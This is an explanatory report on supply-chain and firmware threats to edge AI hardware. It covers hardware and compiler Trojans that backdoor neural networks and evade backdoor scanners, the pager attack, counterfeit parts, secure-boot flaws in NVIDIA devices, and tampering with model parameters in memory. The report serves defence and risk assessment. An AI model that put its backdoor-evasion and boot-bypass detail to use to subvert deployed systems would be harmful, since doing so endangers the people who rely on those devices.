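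They tested this attack, called HAMLOCK, on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories). The one-neuron versions worked on 100% of marked images in all four, and the three-neuron version on 93% to 100%. Without the altered hardware, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6% of marked images. The changes to the model reduced its accuracy on ordinary images slightly, by up to 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet.

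The evidence that the model passes inspection is strong. Two programs that scan models for backdoors flagged none of the altered ones. Two other methods, which look for marked images by analysing activity inside the model, did no better than chance, although they caught between 81% and 100% of marked images in tests on a conventional backdoor. Retraining the model did not remove the new backdoor. Two further methods, which need only a system's inputs and outputs, performed at about chance level in tests of the model and altered hardware together.

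The evidence about the chip is weaker. Amgain and colleagues call the hardware Trojan "undetectable" and say that it adds as little as 0.01% to area and power, which is their most favourable figure. The Trojan takes up 71 or 100 square micrometres, depending on the number of neurons, so the percentage depends mainly on the size of the accelerator. It adds less than 0.01% to the area of the largest of their three accelerators, but up to 0.10% to the area and 3.39% to the power of the smallest. Edge devices tend to have small, low-power accelerators, so the higher figures may be more relevant to them. All these figures are design-software estimates for a 45 nm process, not measurements of a real chip.

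The researchers ran no hardware detection tests. They argued that testers could never try enough inputs to activate the trigger, that useful power measurements often require special sensors on the chip, and that normal variation between chips would hide the Trojan.

Two other studies partly support this argument. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, measured four circuits on 25 copies of a test chip and found that their total power varied by about 3% to 11% between copies. An engineer who measured only total power could easily miss an increase of 3.39%. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, found that leading machine-learning detectors failed to spot Trojan-like circuits in designs of realistic size. The HAMLOCK Trojan may well be hard to detect, but no one has shown that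 it is undetectable. Neither study tested it, and there are more sensitive methods than measuring total power.

### Adding a Trojan through the compiler

An attacker can also target the software that generates an accelerator. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a compressed neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) modifies FINN to add a Trojan to the circuits it generates. A developer could give the modified compiler a clean model and receive an accelerator containing a Trojan, with the model and its parameters unchanged.

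The Trojan acts on the accelerator's last layer, which produces a score for each possible answer. It counts images and changes the scores when the count reaches five. The researchers tried three payloads: raising the score of one answer, swapping the scores of two answers, and lowering the score of one answer. Each payload acted either on every fifth image or on all images from the fifth onwards. They ran the resulting accelerators on a small FPGA board, with these results:

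| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one score | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one score | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one score | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
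| Lower one score | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

In the worst case, the accelerator gives the same answer to every image from the fifth onwards, so with ten possible answers it is right about one time in ten. The Trojan barely affected speed and changed power use by no more than 11 milliwatts, out of roughly 2 watts. It used up to 6.71% more of the FPGA's basic logic elements in the MNIST accelerator and up to 2.50% more in the larger CIFAR-10 one. This increase is far larger than in the other two studies, but a developer who has never seen a clean version would have nothing to compare it with.

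FINN's check missed all six versions of the Trojan. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. This shows that the check is weak rather than that the Trojan is well hidden, because five images in a row without a reset would have fired the trigger. The damage is clear in the researchers' accuracy measurements, which used batches of 1,000 images, and any developer who measured accuracy on the finished board would notice a drop from 93% to 10%.

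The mildest version is harder to spot because it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might attribute to compression. Comparing each answer with that of a software version would be more sensitive than measuring accuracy. An accuracy drop of 0.9 points means the Trojan changed the answer for at least 0.9% of images. The chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* randomly chosen images is then at most 0.991ⁿ, which falls below 1% after about 510 images. Longer testing would therefore almost certainly have caught every version tried.

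Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could respond by choosing a higher count. But the Trojan still has to fire while the device is in use. A camera that processes ten images a second will process about 3.2 billion in ten years. At the speeds measured on the board, a tester could run that many images in 18 days on the CIFAR-10 accelerator and in just over an hour on the MNIST one. A patient tester could therefore expose a Trojan that relies on counting alone. A trigger that also required a specific image could stay hidden, because the tester would be very unlikely to guess the image. The researchers plan to study triggers that depend on the input.

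### How much access does each attack require?

The compiler attack requires the least access. The attacker must control some part of the developer's FINN software, but does not need the model, the training data or a contact in a factory. The attacker could be a rogue member of the development team or someone who tampered with the software before the developer installed it. The attack affects only accelerators built with the altered compiler.

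The parameter-replacing Trojan requires access at two times. Someone must add the circuit before or during manufacture, and someone must later get into a device in use, copy its model and load the replacement parameters. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest that this second stage could happen during a routine inspection, after a break-in or over a remote connection. The people involved at each stage need not know the details of the other. If the owner updates the model, the attacker may have to repeat the second stage, because the Trojan, as built, works only with the original model. The researchers believe that states and multinational companies could carry out such an attack.

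HAMLOCK requires full knowledge of the model and control over the design or manufacture of the accelerator. Amgain and colleagues describe two ways to get both. In the first, the customer downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, then orders hardware from a malicious manufacturer. In the second, the customer sends a clean model to the manufacturer, which alters both the model and the chip. This is simpler for the attacker because one company makes both changes. The customer still has the original model, but the researchers consider it practically impossible to check the parameters inside the finished device.

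Amgain and colleagues focus on accelerators custom-made for edge devices. Many camera companies instead buy a general-purpose module and load their own model onto it. To attack one of these modules, its maker would also have to control the software that prepares the model, so that the altered neurons run on the altered circuits. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widespread reports of such attacks on AI accelerators in use.

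### Would a foundry risk its business?

A foundry has a strong commercial reason not to tamper with its customers' chips. If one customer found a Trojan, the others would have good reason to leave. The altered chips would also stay with customers for years as physical evidence. In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha assume that a foundry's owner is trustworthy, because it has legal and financial obligations to its customers, but they do not assume this of individual employees, whom a competitor could bribe.

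Perez and Pagliarini studied what such an employee could do with only the finished layout. They had a 65 nm test chip manufactured with four encryption circuits, each containing a Trojan that leaked the secret key through small changes in power use. Preparing and inserting the Trojans took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing, compared with more than five hours to lay out the original chip. The Trojans worked in all 25 copies they tested.

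The experiment has limits as evidence about AI hardware. The time does not include finding the important circuits in the layout, and how long that takes depends on the attacker's skill. The researchers also laid out the target themselves, and a commercial SoC is much larger. An encryption key is an easier target than a model that the customer may not have trained yet. A foundry employee who wanted to use the parameter-replacing Trojan would need an accomplice with later access to the devices. Perez and Pagliarini expected that taking the chip apart layer by layer would probably reveal their Trojan, but noted that companies don't normally do this.

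A dishonest employee's changes could also blend in with legitimate ones. Foundries routinely edit layouts to suit their equipment, for example by widening lines that are too thin to print, so a customer can't treat every change to its design as tampering. Bloom and colleagues propose that the foundry's computers log each edit and who made it, sign the log and send it to the customer. The chip would also carry a printed code derived from the log. This would help an honest foundry owner catch a dishonest employee, provided employees could not tamper with the computers' hardware. It would offer much less protection against a dishonest owner.

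A government could also change a foundry's incentives by ordering it to cooperate and shielding it from the consequences. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that no defence is practical against an attacker with unrestricted control over manufacturing. Customers of a foundry with that control would depend almost entirely on its incentives not to attack them.

The commercial argument applies less to other suppliers. A small company that licenses circuits has far less revenue to lose than a foundry, and a volunteer who contributes to an open-source compiler may have none. An attacker who could choose would probably avoid the foundry, because tampering there is difficult and leaves permanent evidence.

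Good estimates of the resources an attack would require are still lacking. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* recommends investing in an estimate of the effort, tools and skills needed to insert a Trojan tailored to a particular chip. According to *CITADEL* (2026), building realistic Trojans by hand is slow and must be repeated for each design. Researchers have begun using large language models to build Trojans faster for testing detection methods. Attackers could use the same models, so any estimate may soon be out of date.

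## What tampering with components has actually been found?

The most common problem on record is fraud, in which sellers pass off worn or cheap parts as better ones. Proven sabotage is much rarer. The clearest case is the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. Most other famous cases either involve undocumented functions that the manufacturer built in or rest on anonymous sources.

### Counterfeit and recycled parts

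Under the US defence procurement rules quoted by I-Connect007, an electronics trade publisher, counterfeits include genuine parts that someone has altered and knowingly mismarked. Many counterfeits begin as working chips on discarded circuit boards. A dealer removes the chips, erases their markings and prints new ones that show a later date, a higher grade or a more expensive brand. The chips then pass through several brokers, and each sale makes their origin harder to trace. According to SMT007 Magazine (2024), sellers who face a complaint about counterfeits refuse to name their own supplier 32% of the time.

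ERAI, a US company that collects reports of suspect parts, publishes a yearly count. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* for ERAI lists 748 parts, 29.1% fewer than the 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. The 2024 total was the highest since 2015, but 248 of those parts came from a single batch that the US government reported. Without that batch, the fall in 2025 would have been only 7.4%.

These counts are a poor measure of how common counterfeits are. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025, or roughly 515, were suspected counterfeits, while the rest failed to meet their specifications. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of the reports, and makers of finished equipment supplied less than 1%. ERAI's counts omit any bad batch that a camera company throws away without reporting.

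Reports also fell in a year when global chip sales rose by 25.57%. Akhoundov suggests that about 35% of that growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit. But sales of other chips would still have grown by about 17%, so this can't fully explain the fall in reports.

Basic testing misses many counterfeits. Of the suspected counterfeits in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a reported result had passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. A recycled chip can pass because it is a real chip that still works. A memory chip made for indoor use but relabelled for outdoor use might work on a test bench and then fail in the junction camera in freezing weather.

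Obsolete parts made up 60% of ERAI's 2025 reports, and parts still in production made up 36%. The 2026 memory shortage may add to the problem, because NVIDIA's early withdrawals will leave owners of older Jetson modules looking for parts that authorised sellers no longer stock. Shortages also affect parts still in production. If an authorised distributor quotes a delivery time of a year, a small company may have to choose between stopping production and buying from a broker it has never used. The 2025 figures predate most of the 2026 shortage, so they don't measure how much it has increased counterfeiting.

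Counterfeits have also been reported for brands that edge AI developers use. Xilinx, whose FPGAs can serve as AI accelerators, was again the most frequently reported brand in 2025, and Raspberry Pi appeared for the first time. Counterfeiters usually want money rather than access to data, but a company that buys from unknown brokers would also struggle to notice a part altered for another purpose.

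### Devices altered before delivery

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted shipments of equipment, altered the devices and sent them on to their buyers, a practice called interdiction. This evidence is strong because it comes from the agency itself, but the public record contains little about the altered devices.

In *Interdiction in Practice* (2015), Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues inserted a Trojan into a finished commercial high-security USB drive by changing the file that configures its FPGA. The attack required no cooperation from a foundry. This was a laboratory demonstration, but it suggests that edge devices with FPGA accelerators could be vulnerable in transit if they don't check their configuration files.

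The pager attack went further, because the attackers controlled the product before it shipped. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024). Reuters saw photographs of a dismantled battery pack with an explosive charge hidden inside. Israel did not comment at first, but in November 2024 a spokesman for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the operation.

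The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company that had licensed its name. Its chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, denied any involvement. MPR News' *Tracking the exploding pagers used in apparent Israeli attack on Hezbollah* (2024) reports that Hsu blamed BAC Consulting of Budapest and said the pagers contained a chip that Gold Apollo does not use. Three intelligence officers told the New York Times that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies hid the people behind it. According to Dawn's summary of their account, BAC made ordinary pagers for other customers and produced Hezbollah's separately. Examining a pager sold to another customer would therefore not have revealed the tampering. Reuters could not establish where the pagers were made.

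Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport security scanners, which found nothing suspicious because the explosive and its detonator contained no metal. Israeli agents had also created fake online shops and web pages for the battery, a model that did not exist on the market, in case Hezbollah checked the supplier.

Other checks might have exposed the tampering. The Hong Kong company named on one of the websites was not in the city's company register. The battery pack weighed 35 grams but stored only a fraction of the energy expected for its weight. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained too quickly but was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. Comparing the battery's weight with its measured capacity would have been easy, but someone would have had to suspect the battery first.

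A device altered in transit can be compared with a genuine unit from the manufacturer, known as a golden reference. This was impossible in the pager attack because no clean version of the product existed. The licensed brand name offered no protection either, since Gold Apollo had neither designed nor made the device.

### Undocumented functions

A manufacturer may leave a test function or an unused radio in a product without documenting it. This can create a security risk, but it isn't an implant, because nobody has altered the product. A buyer often can't tell an undocumented feature from an implant from the outside.

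**Solar inverters.** An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. In May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that US officials had found unexplained communication equipment in some Chinese-made inverters. One of the two said officials had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters could not determine how many products the officials had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

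The US Department of Energy's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. They found "no definitive evidence" of deliberately added malicious wireless functions, according to the department's unpublished report of 20 January 2026, which the Reuters journalist Groom saw. Two inverters differed from their documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional and non-malicious. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) cites a possible explanation from the report, which is that documentation often lists only the communication features the manufacturer has activated.

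Thirty inverters is a small sample. Even if the laboratories had chosen them at random and never missed an implant, finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 9.5% of inverters contain implants. The department's conclusion also covers only inverters, so it does not settle the claim about radios in batteries. A Danish trade group said that a separate alarm in Denmark over undocumented components in imported energy equipment had no connection to solar power.

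DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) still cited the original report in May without mentioning the American inspection, although it noted that nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Manufacturers openly include remote access for maintenance, so the argument for restricting inverters doesn't depend on hidden radios. The FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, cited remote connectivity and dependence on foreign suppliers when it restricted foreign-made inverters in July. It narrowed the restrictions in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026).

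The **ESP32**, a cheap chip from the Chinese company Espressif, provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in millions of connected devices. *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read and change the chip's memory. The Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced the finding in March 2025 as a "backdoor", which overstated it. All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove 'Debug Commands' Anyway* notes that Tarlogic's conference talk had not called the commands a backdoor. Tarlogic later removed the word from its press release.

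Espressif (2025) replied that the commands were for debugging and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth, other radio signals or the internet. Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) explains that in most products the same program runs the application and the Bluetooth software, so any code that could send the commands already has full access to the chip. The risk is greater if the ESP32 serves as a radio for a separate main chip, because an attacker who had taken over the main chip could use the commands to alter the radio as well. Espressif promised a software fix to remove the commands.

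Attackers have exploited an undocumented hardware function in iPhones. In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had hacked the iPhones of several dozen of its employees, an attack it called Operation Triangulation. The attack had gone unnoticed for years, according to Fortune (2023). Kaspersky did not say who was responsible, but on the day of its announcement Russia's security service, the FSB, accused Apple of helping American spies. SecurityWeek's *Apple Denies Helping US Government Hack Russian iPhones* quotes Apple as saying that it had never worked with any government to add a backdoor to its products.

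Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three Kaspersky researchers, later explained how the attack worked. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without the user doing anything. The attackers then used several software flaws to gain control of the phone's memory, but the chip still protected the most sensitive areas. To bypass this protection, they wrote to hardware registers, which are small storage locations that control parts of a chip. Apple's firmware did not use these registers, and the researchers found no mention of them in any firmware or published source code.

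Larin and colleagues traced the registers to the graphics processor's control unit in five generations of iPhone chips (A12 to A16) and found the same function in the M1 chip for Macs. They first guessed it was a debugging tool. In January 2024 the hardware specialist Hector Martin worked out that a supposed secret code protecting it was an error-correcting code, which suggests the function gives direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory. This makes an innocent origin more plausible, but nobody has publicly explained how the attackers learned to use it. They might have discovered it through long experimentation, or Apple might have revealed it by mistake in an old software release.

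The technical evidence is unusually good because the researchers captured the attackers' code and could test the function themselves. Apple also closed the hole by using its software to block access to the registers. This evidence doesn't support the FSB's accusation, since an outsider could have exploited the function without Apple's help, but it does show that a harmless test function can become as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor.

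### Two disputed cases

In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that they had found a backdoor in the **ProASIC3**, an FPGA used in military equipment. They extracted a secret key that unlocked extra functions through the chip's test port. Someone with physical access and the key could copy the customer's design, reprogram the chip or disable it. The key was the same in four of the manufacturer's product families, and owners could not remove the extra functions with an update.

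The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it had disabled the test function in every chip it shipped and that only a customer's own passcode could open it. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes this reply and the researchers' answer that an attacker could extract the passcode too. Both sides therefore accepted that the function existed but disagreed about how well Microsemi had locked it. According to Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

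News reports presented this as Chinese sabotage. Skorobogatov says that the papers never made this claim. But an earlier letter to governments, which he published on the same page, called the chip American but "manufactured in China" and said that "the manufacturer" had inserted the backdoor, which easily explains the misunderstanding. A researcher quoted by Schneier thought it highly improbable that a factory had added such a complex function, though it could more easily have switched on one that the designer meant to disable. The ProASIC3 backdoor is best understood as a badly protected test function. Woods worked for a company that was selling the scanning technique, which gave the researchers a reason to dramatize the discovery.

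**Supermicro.** In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, whose customers included Apple and Amazon. The article relied on anonymous sources in companies and the US government. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the claim. Apple suggested that the reporters had confused it with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected software driver on a single Supermicro server. Cluley notes in *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* that the US Department of Homeland Security and the British intelligence agency GCHQ backed the companies' denials.

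Supermicro also hired an outside firm to examine its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon. The firm found no malicious hardware, but Fortune (2018) reports that Supermicro did not release the report. Engadget (2018) points out that spies could have altered only a few chosen servers, which an inspection of other boards would miss. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that Bloomberg stood by its story, and Bloomberg published a longer version in 2021. Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced an altered board. An audit can't prove that no such board exists. The failure to produce one still counts against the story more than the companies' denials do, because they had obvious reasons to deny it.

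### Has anyone found a Trojan inserted at a foundry?

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone inserting a hardware Trojan into a customer's commercial chip at a foundry. The known examples come from researchers, such as Perez and Pagliarini, who had a test chip made with a Trojan in it. The two noted in 2021 that very few researchers had shown their Trojans working in physical chips.

How much this absence proves depends on how many chips people examine closely. Suppose there are 10,000 chip designs on the market, and laboratories have taken apart a random 50 of them with an 80% chance of spotting any Trojan. If 10 of the 10,000 designs contained one, the chance that the laboratories would have found nothing is:

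(1 − 0.001 × 0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 96%

If 1,000 designs contained a Trojan, the chance of finding none would fall to (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)⁵⁰, or less than 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that finding no Trojans is reasonable evidence against widespread tampering and almost no evidence against a few targeted attacks. A government or company that found a Trojan might also keep it secret.

The confirmed cases suggest that hidden features can go unnoticed for a long time. Apple's registers were in phones on sale from 2018, and outside researchers discovered them only after attackers had used them against a security company. Hezbollah had the pagers for months. The cases also suggest why foundry Trojans may be rare, since the attackers could reach their targets by setting up a front company, intercepting a parcel or exploiting an existing function.

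Of the seven cases of interception, sabotage or alleged backdoors described here, only the iPhone attack clearly involved edge AI hardware, because the phones' chips include accelerators that run AI models on the device. The attackers used the graphics processor's registers to install spyware, but did not alter the accelerator. The ESP32 can run very small AI models, but the dispute was about its Bluetooth commands. No public case involves someone altering an edge device's hardware to change what its AI model does.

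Counterfeits are harder to count, because ERAI does not report which products the parts were meant for. Some have very probably ended up in AI cameras, which use the same kinds of memory and power chips as other electronics. The town with the junction camera is much more likely to have a worn memory chip with a false label than a Trojan in the accelerator.

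## Who controls the firmware, and how does that control fail?

An attacker who can replace a camera's firmware can make it miss people, copy its footage or stop it from starting, without altering its circuits. Device makers guard against this with secure boot, a chain of signature checks at start-up, which gives control of the firmware to the companies that hold the signing keys. Secure boot works only if those companies protect their keys and sign only secure code, and on widely used hardware they have failed at both.

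### From the boot code to the AI model

When the junction camera powers on, its SoC first runs the boot code, a small program that the chip company builds into the silicon and nobody can later rewrite. This code is the root of trust, which means every later check assumes it is correct.

The boot code loads the bootloader and checks its signature with a public key before running it. The bootloader then prepares the memory and starts the operating system. An attacker could supply a different key along with malicious firmware, so the chip's electronic fuses store a fingerprint of the correct key. Burning the fuses usually fixes the key for the life of the chip, although some chips have room for spare keys.

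According to *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022), the manufacturer of a finished product with an NVIDIA Tegra chip holds the matching secret key. For the junction camera, that would be the camera company, or the module maker if the camera company leaves the job to it. NVIDIA sells Jetson modules with these fuses unburned, and if a company never burns them, its camera will start anyone's firmware.

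Later stages can have different keys and key holders. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Chip company | Chip company, by building it into the silicon |
| Bootloader | Chip company and module maker | Camera company, with the key that matches the fuses |
| Operating system and start-up scripts | Chip company, module maker and open-source developers | Camera company, often with a separate key |
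| Accelerator firmware | Chip company | Chip company or camera company |
| AI model | Camera company or a model supplier | Whoever signs the model file, if anyone does |

Secure boot often does not verify the AI model, so the camera company has to add its own check. NVIDIA signs the models in its online catalogue by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of every file and signing the list. Customers can check the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate. But if a camera company retrains or compresses one of these models, the files change and NVIDIA's signature no longer matches, so the company has to sign the new version itself.

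### Signed code with a flaw

A valid signature shows who approved the code, but the code can still be malicious or flawed. In May 2026 ONEKEY, a European company that sells firmware analysis, found a way to bypass secure boot on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor modules. The bypass relied on NVIDIA's own trusted code.

Kaiser's *Security Advisory* for ONEKEY describes a flaw in how Jetson modules start up. The modules can encrypt their main storage, and a start-up script gets the decryption key from a protected program. The script also read a settings file and could mistake part of its text for a command. Someone with physical access to the device could put a command in that file and take full control early in start-up, while the key was still available. Secure boot did not prevent this because the attacker changed only settings, not the signed code.

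ONEKEY reported the flaw on 20 May. On 13 August NVIDIA replied that it had a fix and would tell its partners before the public. When ONEKEY published its advisory on 3 September, NVIDIA had fixed every major branch of the software except 38.x, which runs only on two Thor modules, the T5000 and T4000. Kaiser recommended that companies that could not update yet put a password on the start-up settings, and that those facing capable attackers also burn their own encryption key into the fuses, because an attacker could otherwise replace the protected settings.

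A few months earlier, on 31 March, NVIDIA (2026) issued a security bulletin on related flaws it had fixed in Jetson and IGX, its platform for industrial and medical machines. The possible effects of one flaw include data tampering and disclosure, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026). Another came from an insecure default setting and could expose encrypted data on devices that shared a machine ID, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. Version 35.6.4 of the Jetson software fixed that flaw, but Kaiser lists the same version as vulnerable to ONEKEY's attack. A camera company that installed the March update promptly therefore had to update again in September.

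heise's *AI platforms* describes an earlier flaw in the recovery mode of both Jetson and IGX Orin that also required physical access. A single mistake by NVIDIA could therefore affect both a factory's Jetson modules and the IGX computers it bought as a backup.

ONEKEY's method requires physical access, which rules out a mass attack over the internet, but a camera on a pole is easier to reach than a server in a locked room. A thief who used the method on a stolen camera could read its stored footage and copy its AI model.

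### A test key in finished products

Secure boot also fails if an attacker has the secret key. Many PCs, servers and edge computers use start-up firmware that follows the UEFI standard. The firmware's master key, the Platform Key, controls the lists of other keys and programs that the firmware trusts. Each manufacturer should create its own Platform Key and keep the secret half safe.

In 2024 the security company Binarly reported in *PKfail* that hundreds of products contained a test key made by American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to device makers. The key's certificate carried the words "DO NOT TRUST". AMI expected manufacturers to replace the key, according to Candid.Technology, but they shipped products that still contained it.

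In 2022, someone leaked the secret half of a Platform Key on the code-sharing site GitHub, TechSpot reports. An attacker with that half could add a key to an affected device's trusted list and then run malicious start-up code with a valid signature. The leak exposed products from several manufacturers because they shared the same Platform Key.

More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had an untrusted Platform Key. The oldest of these images dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Among images from the most recent four years, the share was 8%, according to TechSpot. Binarly, which sells a product that looks for such keys, found them on devices with both x86 and ARM processors, and edge AI computers use both types. The percentages count firmware versions, so they don't measure how many devices were affected. They also cover UEFI devices in general, with no separate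 figure for edge AI computers.

The "DO NOT TRUST" warning in the certificate was useless because only a person would have understood it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, points out that no software check stopped manufacturers from including a key with that label. Searching for those words before each release would have caught the key.

Owners can recover from PKfail because UEFI stores the Platform Key in rewritable memory. Microsoft and its partners released a tool to replace the test key, according to CERT/CC. Leaked keys for Boot Guard, Intel's fuse-based version of secure boot, are much harder to recover from. The chip's fuses hold the fingerprint that Boot Guard relies on, so nobody can change it, according to a presentation published by the UEFI Forum (2025). Binarly (2025) still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released that year, after the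 large leaks of 2023.

### Boot code that nobody can patch

A flaw in the boot code is just as permanent. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes one in NVIDIA's Tegra chips, including the Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch. The chips have a recovery mode that lets a factory reload a dead device over USB. On finished products, this mode accepts only signed commands, but the boot code loaded incoming data into memory before checking the signature. A mistake in how the code handled oversized USB requests let that data take over the processor.

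The attack bypassed every later check and gave access to secret keys in the chip's fuses. NVIDIA can correct some boot-code errors with small patches burned into spare fuses, but manufacturers lock those fuses when they finish a product. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices customers already owned. MITRE's *TID-220* notes that only newly made consoles could get a fix.

Temkin believed that the flaw did not affect the next chip, the Tegra X2. But in December 2025, Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* presented another flaw in USB recovery mode that affects every Tegra X2. It also affects the computers that ran versions 2 and 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Red Hot Cyber, NVIDIA cannot fix this flaw with a software update.

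Jetson TX2 modules also use the Tegra X2, so anyone who stocked up on them when NVIDIA announced their early withdrawal bought chips with a publicly known flaw that no update can remove.

An attacker still has to reach a USB connection on each device. A camera company can make that harder by leaving the connector off the outside of the case, although a thief with enough time could probably open the case and reach the board. The company should also give each camera different secret keys, so that someone who extracts them from one camera can't use them on the rest. Exposed keys could also undermine attestation, because a device uses a secret key to sign its statement of what firmware it has loaded.

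### Firmware that the device maker cannot read

Outsiders struggled to find these flaws because the boot code was secret. Temkin worked from code extracted from a chip, and Katze had to copy the code from a development board using fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it makes mistakes. Katze described the flaw publicly more than eight years after the Jetson TX2 went on sale in 2017. A camera company that built on the chip during that time depended on NVIDIA to have checked its own code.

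Access to source code doesn't solve the problem if nobody examines the code closely enough. The Magic Leap One, a mixed-reality headset, also uses the Tegra X2. Its bootloader was based on code that NVIDIA makes available, so Magic Leap could have read that code before shipping the headset. Katze found a flaw in NVIDIA's version and used the flaw to break into the headset without seeing Magic Leap's changes.

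PKfail shows how a supplier's mistake can spread through products whose makers wrote little of the firmware. The firmware for a camera's image sensor or network chip carries the same risk. The camera company may receive it as a finished file, with no source code, and sign it anyway because the product won't work without it. The company's signature then shows only that the file is the one the supplier delivered.

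A large customer can ask for the source code or pay for an independent audit. A small one has less bargaining power, but it can still design the camera so that the network chip can't access main memory directly. A flaw in the chip's firmware would then do less damage, even if the camera company never found it.

### When the updates stop

Katze began the project because Magic Leap had shut down the servers its headset needed for activation, which in Katze's view turned working hardware into "little more than a paperweight". A camera that needs its maker's server could fail in the same way. If the maker only stops issuing updates, the camera keeps working, but flaws build up and the owner may not notice.

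Several companies have to act before a fix reaches the town. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes*, a 2025 announcement about its Jetson software, says developers can install fixes directly on NVIDIA's development kits, but customers who use their own version of the operating system's kernel must add the fixes themselves. The camera company then has to test the result, sign it and send it to every camera. If the camera company stops, NVIDIA's new fixes won't reach the town's cameras.

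Hardware can also stay on sale after its software is out of date. The announcement covers JetPack 5, 6 and 7, but the TX2 modules run JetPack 4, and it is unclear from the announcement whether that version had the same flaws. Connect Tech can still ship TX2 modules in 2027, so buyers should ask how long NVIDIA will fix the software as well as how long the modules will be available.

Secure boot can make matters worse when updates end. If the camera company goes bankrupt, another company could write a fix, but the cameras would reject it unless it was signed with the original key. Lu ran into a similar restriction when trying to repair a broken SHIELD TV, NVIDIA's media player, which only NVIDIA's factories could reload. Lu got around it by exploiting the boot-code flaw from 2018, which would also help a thief.

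A town could avoid depending on such a flaw by requiring the camera company to deposit its signing key with a trustee, who would release it if the company closed. A legal duty to provide updates would not help much after the closure. The deposit would create another copy of the key that someone could steal, and the town would still need engineers who could maintain the software.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

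The signature on a model file doesn't protect the model's parameters once they are in memory, where other software may be able to change them. Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security products, published a study of this problem on 29 October 2026. NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

The researchers altered the parameters of running AI models in two demonstrations. One model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that, according to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

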